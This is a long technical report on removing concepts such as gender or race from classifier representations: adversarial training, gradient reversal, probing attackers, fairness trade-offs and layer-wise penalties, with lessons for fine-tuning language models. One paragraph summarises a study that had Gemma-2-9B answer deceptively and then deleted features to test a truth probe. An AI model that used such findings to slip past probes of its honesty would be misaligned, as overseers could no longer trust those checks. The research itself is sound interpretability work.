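# Removing Concepts from Classifiers During Training, and the Lessons for Fine-Tuning Language Models

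## Why a concept is removed from a classifier, and at what point

Concept removal techniques aim to stop a neural network from basing its predictions on an attribute its developers consider irrelevant or unfair, such as a person's gender or the background of a photograph. They try to remove the attribute from the network's internal vectors, the numbers from which it computes its answer. Researchers have developed these techniques for classifiers since about 2015 and have more recently applied some of the ideas to language models.

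Occupation prediction shows why someone would want to remove a concept, in this case gender, from a classifier. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence that names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. Their simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur, correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons in the test data and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a pool even more male than the profession. The rarer a gender was in an occupation, the worse the classifier tended to be at recognising its members.

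The obvious way to keep a classifier from using gender is to delete the words that reveal it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs" from the text. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy hardly changed, but large gaps remained in some occupations. New classifiers, trained on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, could still predict gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy (chance is 50%). Words like "husband" and "women" helped them do so. Too many other words correlate with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all, which is why researchers are interested in intervening further inside the network.

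### Terms and notation

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) uses x for an input, y for the task label the classifier should predict, and z for an attribute it should not use. In this report, z is called the concept. For the biographies, y is the occupation and z is gender. The encoder is the part of the network that turns x into a vector h, the representation. The last part, c, computes the prediction ŷ = c(h). The whole case for removing a concept is that ŷ depends on x only through h, so a concept that is entirely missing from h cannot influence the prediction.

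A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read z from h.

A spurious correlation is a link between z and y that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a set of CVs, half of them from managers, in which few of the managers are women. A classifier trained on these CVs may learn to favour men. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two usual sources of such links. One is a common cause of y and z. The other is selection. For example, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, then genre predicts rating in the dataset even if it does not in general.

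Average accuracy barely reflects the damage, because few examples break the correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore split the data into groups, one for each combination of y and z, and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For Waterbirds, their best-known test, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy as its main measure, on Waterbirds and other datasets.

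### Three aims that often go under one name

People remove concepts for different reasons, and the literature often treats them as one.

Hiding z means preventing anyone who obtains h from working out z. To test this, researchers train a new probe, called an attacker, after removal is finished. Leakage is the attacker's success beyond the proper baseline. That baseline must be chosen carefully because, when sentiment and gender are correlated, an attacker can score well on gender merely by detecting sentiment. In experiments with this correlation, Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested the attacker on balanced data.

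Fairness concerns the classifier's predictions, ŷ. Demographic parity requires ŷ to be independent of z, so that both groups receive each prediction equally often. Equalised odds requires independence only among examples with the same y. The surgeon classifier violates equalised odds because it recognises real surgeons at different rates for the two groups.

Robustness means that accuracy survives when the correlation between z and y weakens or reverses. Worst-group accuracy is the common measure.

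If hiding succeeds completely, against every possible attacker, demographic parity follows at once, since ŷ is computed from h. Unfortunately that may be a bad bargain. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any binary classifier satisfying demographic parity obeys

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(y=1 | z=0) − P(y=1 | z=1)|,

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups. The reasoning is simple. Suppose 30% of the men in a pool are surgeons and 10% of the women. Demographic parity forces the classifier to label the same share p of each group "surgeon". It must then be wrong about at least |0.3 − p| of the men and |0.1 − p| of the women, and these add up to at least 0.2 whatever p is. A perfect classifier, which would satisfy equalised odds, is ruled out. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026)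 accordingly urges practitioners to compare the groups' base rates before they enforce demographic parity.

In practice, hiding is partial, and partial hiding is only loosely related to fairness. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared eight ways of training a classifier on the biographies and on a set of tweets. They scored fairness by how far the rate of correct recognition differs between groups, with 100 for no difference. On the biographies, ordinary training scored 85.1. A model that received gender as an extra input, with balanced training to keep it from exploiting the correlation, scored 90.4, close to the best result of 90.6, although an attacker could read gender from it 100% of the time. The method that hid gender best, lowering the attacker's accuracy from 98.0% to 76.3%, had the lowest fairness score, 84.3. They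 also report correlations between hiding and fairness of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. Those coefficients are rough because they come from distributions fitted to five runs of each method, so the individual counterexamples are stronger evidence. The mismatch arises partly because the attacker looks for gender across the whole dataset, while the fairness score compares men and women within each occupation.

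Fairness and robustness are closer relatives, under one reading of fairness. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider cases where y and z both cause x, as pneumonia and sex both shape a chest X-ray. Write R(z,y) for the average loss on examples with concept z and label y. The overall loss is

Σ_y P(y) · [P(z=0 | y) R(0,y) + P(z=1 | y) R(1,y)].

When the correlation changes but the frequency of the disease does not, only the weights P(z | y) change. Equalised odds requires predictions to be independent of z given y. R(0,y) then equals R(1,y), so the loss stays stable when the weights change. That loss can still be high, since a classifier that labels everyone healthy also meets the condition. Demographic parity, however, conflicts with the best stable predictor whenever the disease is more common in one sex, because a good predictor will then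 flag that sex more often.

Makar and D'Amour tested this on X-rays. They skewed the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary network did best on test data with the same skew, and its performance fell quickly as the skew changed.

How to remove a concept z from a classifier depends on why z is correlated with the label y, and on whether y causes the input x or x causes y. In the analysis of Veitch and colleagues, if y causes x, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the text of the review, a predictor unaffected by z must be independent of z given y. If x causes y, as when a review's text brings in "helpful" votes, and a common cause links y to z, the predictor must instead be independent of z without conditioning on y. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can discard useful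 information or fail to protect against z.

### Present in the representation, but not used

A classifier can also become robust while h still encodes the concept. If the last part of the network is linear, it computes a weighted sum of the entries of h. When the background varies only along directions with zero weight, a probe can still read it from h, but it has no effect on the prediction.

Something close to this happens on Waterbirds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally and then tested it on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy went from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the encoder had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were causing errors. In their main experiment, they froze the encoder and refitted only the final layer on a small set of images with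 equal groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Because the encoder was frozen, an attacker could still read as much from h as before.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses a concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Using BERT's vectors, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet after they projected out every direction their probes could find for this property, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, cut that accuracy to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Across the six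 properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal.

If accuracy stays the same after a concept is removed, that result is easier to trust than a drop. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that when concept and task are correlated, a probe for the concept may also use task features, even when the concept's own features would suffice. Projecting out the probe's direction then hurts task accuracy, which looks like evidence that the classifier used the concept. In their analysis, the projection can even make a classifier that ignored gender start to depend on it, because the slanted projection mixes gender into the feature for profession. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise lists clean erasure among the assumptions of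 amnesic probing.

Newer work finds the same gap in larger and different networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, probes could read the count from some final-layer vectors that no longer affected the answer. It also reports that some middle-layer vectors affected the answer even though probes could read little from them. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

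Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, split its activations into thousands of features, and deleted chosen sets of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

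A classifier can use a concept without causing harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network put attention weight on the word "women" even for occupations with little or no gap between the sexes. Attention weights are only a loose measure of use, but we still need separate tests for whether a classifier leaks a concept, depends on it, or produces unfair outcomes.

### Where one can intervene

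| Point | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The inputs, or the mix of examples | Deleting pronouns; equalising group sizes |
| Encoder, during training | The encoder's weights | Training against an adversary, a probe that learns alongside the encoder while the encoder learns to make it fail (usually by gradient reversal) |
| Finished representation | The vector h, with the encoder frozen | Linear projection or erasure, as in INLP and LEACE |
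| Final layer | Only the map from h to ŷ | Refitting on balanced groups |

Balancing the data does not hide a concept. Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets, with race and sentiment exactly balanced, and an attacker could still predict the author's race (inferred from dialect) with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 73.5% when the two were correlated. If the goal is only robustness, one can change the training objective without removing the concept. Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%.

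Training-time removal means any procedure that trains at least part of the network while the concept is being removed from the representation, or afterwards. This includes adversarial training and erasing the concept at every step while the encoder learns. It also includes a procedure from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which trains the network on y, projects the concept out of h, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on the projected vectors. Those vectors lack the directions that the projection removed, so the refitted layer cannot learn to rely on them. The definition excludes projection without any retraining, as in amnesic probing. It also excludes deleting words, minimising the worst group's loss and refitting on balanced groups, since none of them takes the concept out of h, but removal has to outperform these three alternatives to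 be worth using.

### The same problem in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained to predict text from a very large corpus and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour a developer wants. Those examples can also contain patterns the developer did not intend the model to learn. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" were correlated with contradiction in the training data, and the model scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on its worst group. A model that writes free text can show an unwanted trait learned this way in situations unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, and there is often no label z for detecting it.

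## Training the encoder against an adversary

In adversarial training, the adversary learns to predict z from h while the encoder learns to make it fail. Information about z has often remained in h even when the adversary ended up doing no better than chance.

Write L_y for the classifier's loss on the task and L_z for the adversary's loss on the concept. The adversary's weights θ_a minimise L_z. The encoder's weights θ_h and the classifier's weights θ_c minimise

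L_y − λ L_z,

where λ sets how much hiding the concept counts against doing the task. Training looks for a saddle point, a setting at which neither side can do better by changing its own weights alone.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to do this with ordinary training software. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. One training step then runs as follows:

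1. The encoder computes h from x, and the classifier predicts y from h. The reversal layer passes h on to the adversary unchanged, and the adversary predicts z.
2. The software computes both losses and works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects them (the gradient). The classifier's weights move to reduce L_y and the adversary's weights move to reduce L_z, as in normal training.
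3. Between the adversary and the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient of L_z by −λ. With learning rate μ, the encoder's update is therefore

θ_h ← θ_h − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_h − λ ∂L_z/∂θ_h).

Suppose, for example, that h is a single number, 0.5, and the adversary estimates the probability that the writer is a woman as σ(2h), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The estimate is then 0.73. If the writer is a woman, the gradient of L_z with respect to h is 2 × (0.73 − 1) = −0.54, so ordinary training would raise h and move the estimate closer to 1. With λ = 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient to +0.54, so training lowers h and makes the estimate less accurate.

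An untrained adversary gives a noisy signal, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to about 1, using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training. In a longer follow-up, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 instead of −λ, and λ weights the adversary's loss, so it also scales the adversary's steps.

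### From domain adaptation to fairness

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a network trained on labelled images from one source to work on unlabelled images from another, a different goal from fairness. Their z was the source of each image. When they trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on the same digits blended into colour photographs, the adversary raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%. Training on labelled blended digits gave 98.9%. When they trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the adversary raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1%, but the method failed in the opposite direction.

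Their theoretical argument shows that the error on the new source is at most the sum of the error on the old source, a term for how well the best classifier of a certain kind can tell the two sources apart, and a constant. The adversary's success estimates the second term only if the adversary is close to that best classifier, and this condition caused trouble later. A poor adversary makes the two sources look more alike than they are.

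Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, applied the idea to fairness. They imagined an organisation that sells representations of its data to buyers whose intentions it does not know, and wanted any classifier built on those representations to treat two groups alike. They scored the adversary by its accuracy on group 0 plus its accuracy on group 1, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

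They then proved that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of any classifier that uses h. Suppose a classifier gives the positive label to 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary could copy it and guess "group 0" whenever the label is positive. It would be correct for 60% of each group, for a score of 0.2, which equals the gap. The best adversary does at least as well, so if its score is close to 0, every classifier that uses h is close to parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives y.

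In a real training run, the adversary is only as good as gradient descent has made it so far. Madras and colleagues trained a new probe afterwards, on health insurance records with age over or under 70 as the concept. It reached 76.1% accuracy, against 78.7% for an ordinary network and about 74% for always giving the more common answer. Training had therefore removed more than half of the ordinary network's advantage over that baseline. Classifiers built on these representations were also tested on ten new medical predictions, and were the fairest of the five methods compared on seven.

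Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary only the prediction ŷ, or ŷ and the true label y for equalised odds. Besides training the model to raise the adversary's loss, they subtracted from the task gradient its component along the adversary's gradient, so that learning the task could not help the adversary. On census data, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The rate at which the model wrongly predicted a high income rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The share of high earners it missed also became nearly equal for women and men, mostly because the share for men rose from 36.7% to 43.5%.

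This kind of adversary acts on the output, so it may not remove the concept from h at all. When Madras and colleagues trained a similar model, a new probe recovered age with 78.7% accuracy, the same as from the ordinary network.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that their method reaches the chosen fairness condition if training converges, under assumptions that they admitted most neural networks do not meet. They described training as "often touchy" because it quickly diverges with the wrong settings. Raising the adversary's weight over time helped. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which uses the method to stop prediction errors from correlating with a chosen variable, reports that if the weight is too low, the model just minimises its prediction error and the bias stays.

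### A new probe finds what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a concept is gone when the adversary predicts it no better than chance. They used two collections of tweets, each with about 160,000 for training and 10,000 for evaluation. One task was to predict sentiment, which was labeled using emojis that were then deleted from the text. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. The concepts to be removed were race, gender and age. Each data set was balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy for every task and concept.

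Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector after each word. The final vector, h, had 300 numbers. The classifier and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer each. After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

With sentiment as the task and race as the concept, the adversary's accuracy peaked early, dropped, and then fluctuated around chance. After 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%. The attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The other pairs gave the same picture:

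| Task | Concept | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed a fair amount of information about race but very little about gender or age, even though the adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case.

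Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raising λ from 1 to as much as 5, or training several adversaries at once from different random starting points. The next table shows the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each method.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
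| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Higher λ | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting worked best in every case, and none reduced all the attackers to chance accuracy. Strengthening the adversary sometimes made the results worse. With an adversary of 5,000 hidden units, the attacker recovered age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly more than with no adversary. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than chance, and with ten adversaries the model also failed to learn the main task.

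The problem was worse when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. A single ordinary adversary lowered the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, while larger adversaries left it between 63.8% and 69.4%. Five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

To find where the encoder stored information about race, Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two trained encoders, one of which leaked more than the other. With the word vectors from the leakier encoder and the LSTM from the other, the attacker predicted race with 59.3% accuracy. The reverse combination raised this to 67.8%, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined words. The word vectors also leaked some information. Tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly, perhaps because training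 had updated the vectors of rare words too few times to remove the information about race.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether overfitting could explain this result, with the encoder and adversary removing all the information from the training tweets but not from others. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. If overfitting were the cause, the attackers should have performed at chance, but they reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy, so the information was still in the encodings of the tweets the adversary had trained on.

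A better explanation is that, during training, the adversary's weights fit the representation from before the encoder's latest change. In the earlier example, h is one number and the adversary predicts "woman" when h is positive. The encoder can defeat it by giving women negative values and men positive ones. The adversary is then wrong about everyone, which the objective rewards even more than guessing, but h still separates the groups perfectly and a new probe would immediately learn the reversed rule. By the time the adversary has learned that rule, the encoder may have changed again. The adversary's accuracy can therefore swing around 50% while the representation still contains a lot of information about z.

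The adversary can also get stuck. In the same example, the gradient that reaches the encoder is proportional to the adversary's weight on h. If that weight reaches zero, the adversary's predictions no longer depend on h, and the encoder receives no gradient from the adversary, whatever h contains.

In a real network, h has hundreds of dimensions, and z can be spread over many of them. The encoder has to defeat only one probe with one particular set of weights, and it can do so by moving the information to parts of h that the probe does not use. An attacker has an easier task, because the encoder stays fixed while the attacker's probe trains, and that training can continue for as long as needed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also proved that, when concept and task are correlated, the adversarial objective can favour an encoder that keeps the concept.

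### Does the recovered information carry over to new data?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), a reply that Elazar co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues questioned what the attackers had found. A probe with hundreds of inputs can pick up chance patterns in a particular sample, such as a topic popular with its older users. These patterns would not bias the classifier's decisions about people outside that sample.

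Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for gender and age, and also tested the attackers on other collections. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy on held-out tweets from the original collection was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. For gender, it was 50.7% and 52.6% on two other sets of tweets, and between 48.3% and 50.0% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. For age, it stayed near 50% on reviews and social media but reached 55.1% on blogs. The researchers concluded that the leakage was mostly specific to the original sample.

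That is a fair correction for gender and age, and a good reason to require testing on new samples. It does not show that adversarial training works, however. Attackers trained on the ordinary encoder, with no adversary, also failed on new data, where their accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 50% or 51%. The experiment cannot show whether adversarial training removes transferable leakage, because there was hardly any to begin with, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested the old attackers on new data instead of training new ones there, so a representation of blog posts might still reveal gender to a probe trained on blogs.

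They did not retest race, where the leakage was largest, so the 59.7% on unseen tweets stands. But those tweets came from the same corpus, whose race labels partly reflect the words in the tweets.

### Adversaries that must differ

Using several adversaries helps only if they learn different features. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, found that adversaries with different random starting points tend to learn similar features, so the group behaves much like one adversary. Each adversary first turns h into its own hidden vector. To make the adversaries differ, the paper adds a penalty that grows as any two of these vectors overlap more and is smallest when they are orthogonal.

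They tested this on sentiment and race in tweets. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced. Their encoder was a fixed network already trained on emojis, followed by two layers that they trained. The recognition gap below is the difference in true positive rate between the two groups, and the ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs.

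| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Recognition gap | Attacker on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5% |

The penalty made the results fairer and steadier. Yet a linear attacker predicted race from h almost as well as before, even though the adversaries used in training were more powerful, nonlinear networks. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed encoder, and suggest that the whole network would have to train against the adversary. However, an attacker's accuracy at predicting race from the classifier's final scores fell from 70.1% to 61.1%.

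As in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, the classifier could become fairer while h still revealed the concept. Increasing the adversary's weight, λ, reduced the gaps up to a point, but values from about 16 upwards made the model more biased.

### Natural language inference

The same methods can be used when the concept has no label. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a widely used data set, left clues to the answer in their wording, such as the word "nobody" in contradictions. A model that is given only the hypothesis gets about 69% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer.

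Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derived an adversary for this case. Their idea was to train a model to predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the answer y, since no one can do that from the hypothesis alone. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H) + log p(P | H),

and they treated the last term as constant. The first term is the ordinary task. The second rewards the model when y is hard to predict from H, and they estimated it with an adversary that receives only the representation of the hypothesis and predicts y.

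On a toy data set where an added letter gave away the answer, ordinary training scored 50% when tested without the letter, while adversarial training with strong settings scored 100%. Adversarial training on SNLI improved accuracy on 9 of 12 other data sets, mostly by less than two percentage points. The settings were chosen separately for each target data set, which inflates these results. On SNLI-hard, a subset of SNLI that should contain fewer giveaways and so seems the most natural test, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%.

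Adversarial training also left clues to the label in the representation. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors. The classifier did nearly as well as a model trained on hypotheses alone. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, accuracy reached 63.3%, probably because the word vectors, which training did not update, already carried most of the clues. A second method, which pairs hypotheses with random premises and reverses the gradient when the model still predicts the label, removed more of them but lowered accuracy on the SNLI test set from 84.2% to 78.3%.

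Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, asked how many adversaries it would take. After each run they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors and reported the best one, a stricter test than a single attacker. The number they needed depended on the size of h:

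| Dimensions of h | No adversary | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

This fits the idea that a large representation has more places for information to move to. Unlike Elazar and Goldberg, they could train with 20 adversaries. One likely reason is that they averaged the adversaries' losses, whereas Elazar and Goldberg added them, so each new adversary also increased the total pressure on the encoder.

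The reduction held only for new classifiers of the same kind as the adversaries used in training. With 512 dimensions and five linear adversaries, new linear classifiers reached 44% accuracy, but new nonlinear ones reached 66%, about the same as linear classifiers with no removal. Training with nonlinear adversaries instead lowered the nonlinear classifiers' accuracy to 60% but raised the linear classifiers' accuracy to 55%. Stacey and colleagues therefore recommend an adversary at least as complex as the classifier that will use the representation. If that classifier is linear, preventing linear classifiers from detecting the bias may be enough to stop it from relying on the bias.

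Removing more of the bias was associated with somewhat higher accuracy on other test sets. Average accuracy across 13 test sets rose by 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 points with twenty, though most of the 2.5-point gain came from two data sets, where accuracy rose by 12.2 and 13.5 points. On SNLI-hard, the 1.6-point gain with twenty adversaries was statistically significant, but the 1.1-point gain with one was not.

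### Adversarial removal since 2025

Recent work has found the same weaknesses with other kinds of data. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) applies gradient reversal to vectors that identify a speaker by voice, with gender, age and accent as the concepts to remove. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 hid gender and accent better from linear probes, but it also raised the equal error rate (the error at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common) from 23.8% to 29.2%. Nonlinear probes could still detect demographic information at the strongest setting.

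In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions correlated less with the true attributes as training went on, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attributes. According to the paper, this happened because the adversary had limited capacity and the attributes correlated with the prediction target.

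*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) applies gradient reversal to fine-tuning language models that summarise text and whose internal vectors might reveal a person's race. It trains LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, while the original model stays fixed. Each step combines a batch of ordinary fine-tuning examples with an equally large batch of prompts balanced across five racial groups. The adapters learn the task from the first batch, and the reversed gradient from the second trains them to make race harder to predict. The paper defines leakage as how far a probe's accuracy is from the 20% expected by chance, so accuracy below chance also counts as leakage.

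## Linear adversaries at several layers

Most of the adversaries described so far read a single vector h near the end of the network, and most need a concept label for every training example. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) attaches linear adversaries to several layers of an image classifier at once. It fits them on a separate set of images that illustrates the concept, so the training data need no concept labels.

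### Concept activation vectors

The separate set of examples comes from interpretability research. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to test, for example, whether a trained network uses stripes to recognise zebras. They ran pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and recorded the activations of one layer, the numbers that the layer outputs. They then trained a linear classifier on these activations to tell the two sets of pictures apart. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the side of the striped pictures. Sometimes 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to find a useful vector.

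To see whether the network uses the concept, they calculated how the score f for "zebra" changes when the activations h(x) move a tiny step along v:

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v.

With this measure they found that the concept "female" mattered for the class "apron" in a widely used network that nobody had trained to recognise gender. They also found that linear classifiers detected colours well at every layer but detected objects more accurately in later layers.

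### Penalising the length of the vector

Klochkov and colleagues use the length of v to measure how much a layer encodes the concept. For each chosen layer k, with output h_k, they define v_k as the vector v that minimises

(average log loss of σ(v · h_k) on the concept examples) + (λ/2)‖v‖².

Here λ keeps v from growing too large. The network then trains to minimise

L_y + γ Σ_k ‖v_k‖²,

where γ sets how much removal counts against the task. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, v_k is zero exactly when both sets have the same average output at layer k. No linear probe can then beat a constant guess on those examples, though a nonlinear one might.

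Klochkov and colleagues call the penalty "purely heuristic", but it avoids one weakness of ordinary adversaries. In the earlier example, the encoder fooled its adversary by swapping the values it gave to men and women. A swap turns v into −v, which has the same length, so the penalty stays the same.

In ordinary adversarial training, the encoder's update treats the adversary's weights as fixed. That would be useless here, because a fixed v has a fixed length whatever the encoder does. The update has to take into account how the best probe would change if the encoder changed slightly. At the best fit, the pull of the examples on v exactly balances the pull of the λ term towards zero. A small change to the encoder's weights W upsets the balance, and v must shift to restore it by

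∂v/∂W = −D⁻¹ ∂g/∂W,

where g is the gradient of the probe's total loss with respect to v, and D is the matrix that describes how g changes as v moves. Some layers of ResNet-50, a common image network, output about 800,000 numbers, so D would have 640 billion entries. Klochkov and colleagues avoid building it by solving a much smaller system, whose size depends on the number of concept examples used in that step.

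The encoder could also shorten v by rescaling its output. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, +1 for striped images and −1 for plain ones, and λ is 0.1. The best v is then about 1.63. If the layer outputs +10 and −10 instead, the best v falls to about 0.52 and the penalty drops by 90%, but the stripes are as easy to read as before. Batch normalisation prevents this by giving each output a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples.

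### Which layers to choose

To find out which layers need the penalty, Klochkov and colleagues drew stripes behind handwritten digits, at an angle that depended on the digit. A network could therefore learn to classify images by the stripes instead of the digit. They tested the network on digits without stripes. The concept examples were digits with and without stripes, and a decoder that reconstructed the image from the representation helped keep training stable.

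With the penalty on the penultimate layer alone, test accuracy reached up to 98% in two networks but only 84% in a third, M7, which had reached 96% early in training and then got worse. M7's last convolutional layer shrinks about 14,000 numbers to 3,000, while the corresponding layers of the other two networks shrink their input by less than half. Adding the penalty to M7's widest layer raised its accuracy to about 98%.

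Klochkov and colleagues suspect that a layer that compresses its input mixes the concept with useful features, so that removing the concept afterwards also damages those features. Their rule is to penalise most of the layers whose output is much larger than the next layer's.

They then tried different combinations of layers in a 14-layer network, where by their count six layers precede a contraction: 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13. Sorting the 15 combinations they report by how many of those six each one includes gives a clear pattern:

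| Layers from the list | Combinations | Accuracy on digits without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Four to six | 5 | 86.1% to 95.6% |
| Two or three | 5 | 49.8% to 79.8% |
| None or one | 5 | 19.7% to 47.0% |

The original table prints these test accuracies under "train" and the training accuracies under "test". The labels must be swapped, because the column marked "test" shows 100% for the combinations that failed, and a network that relies on stripes can score 100% on striped training digits but not on plain ones.

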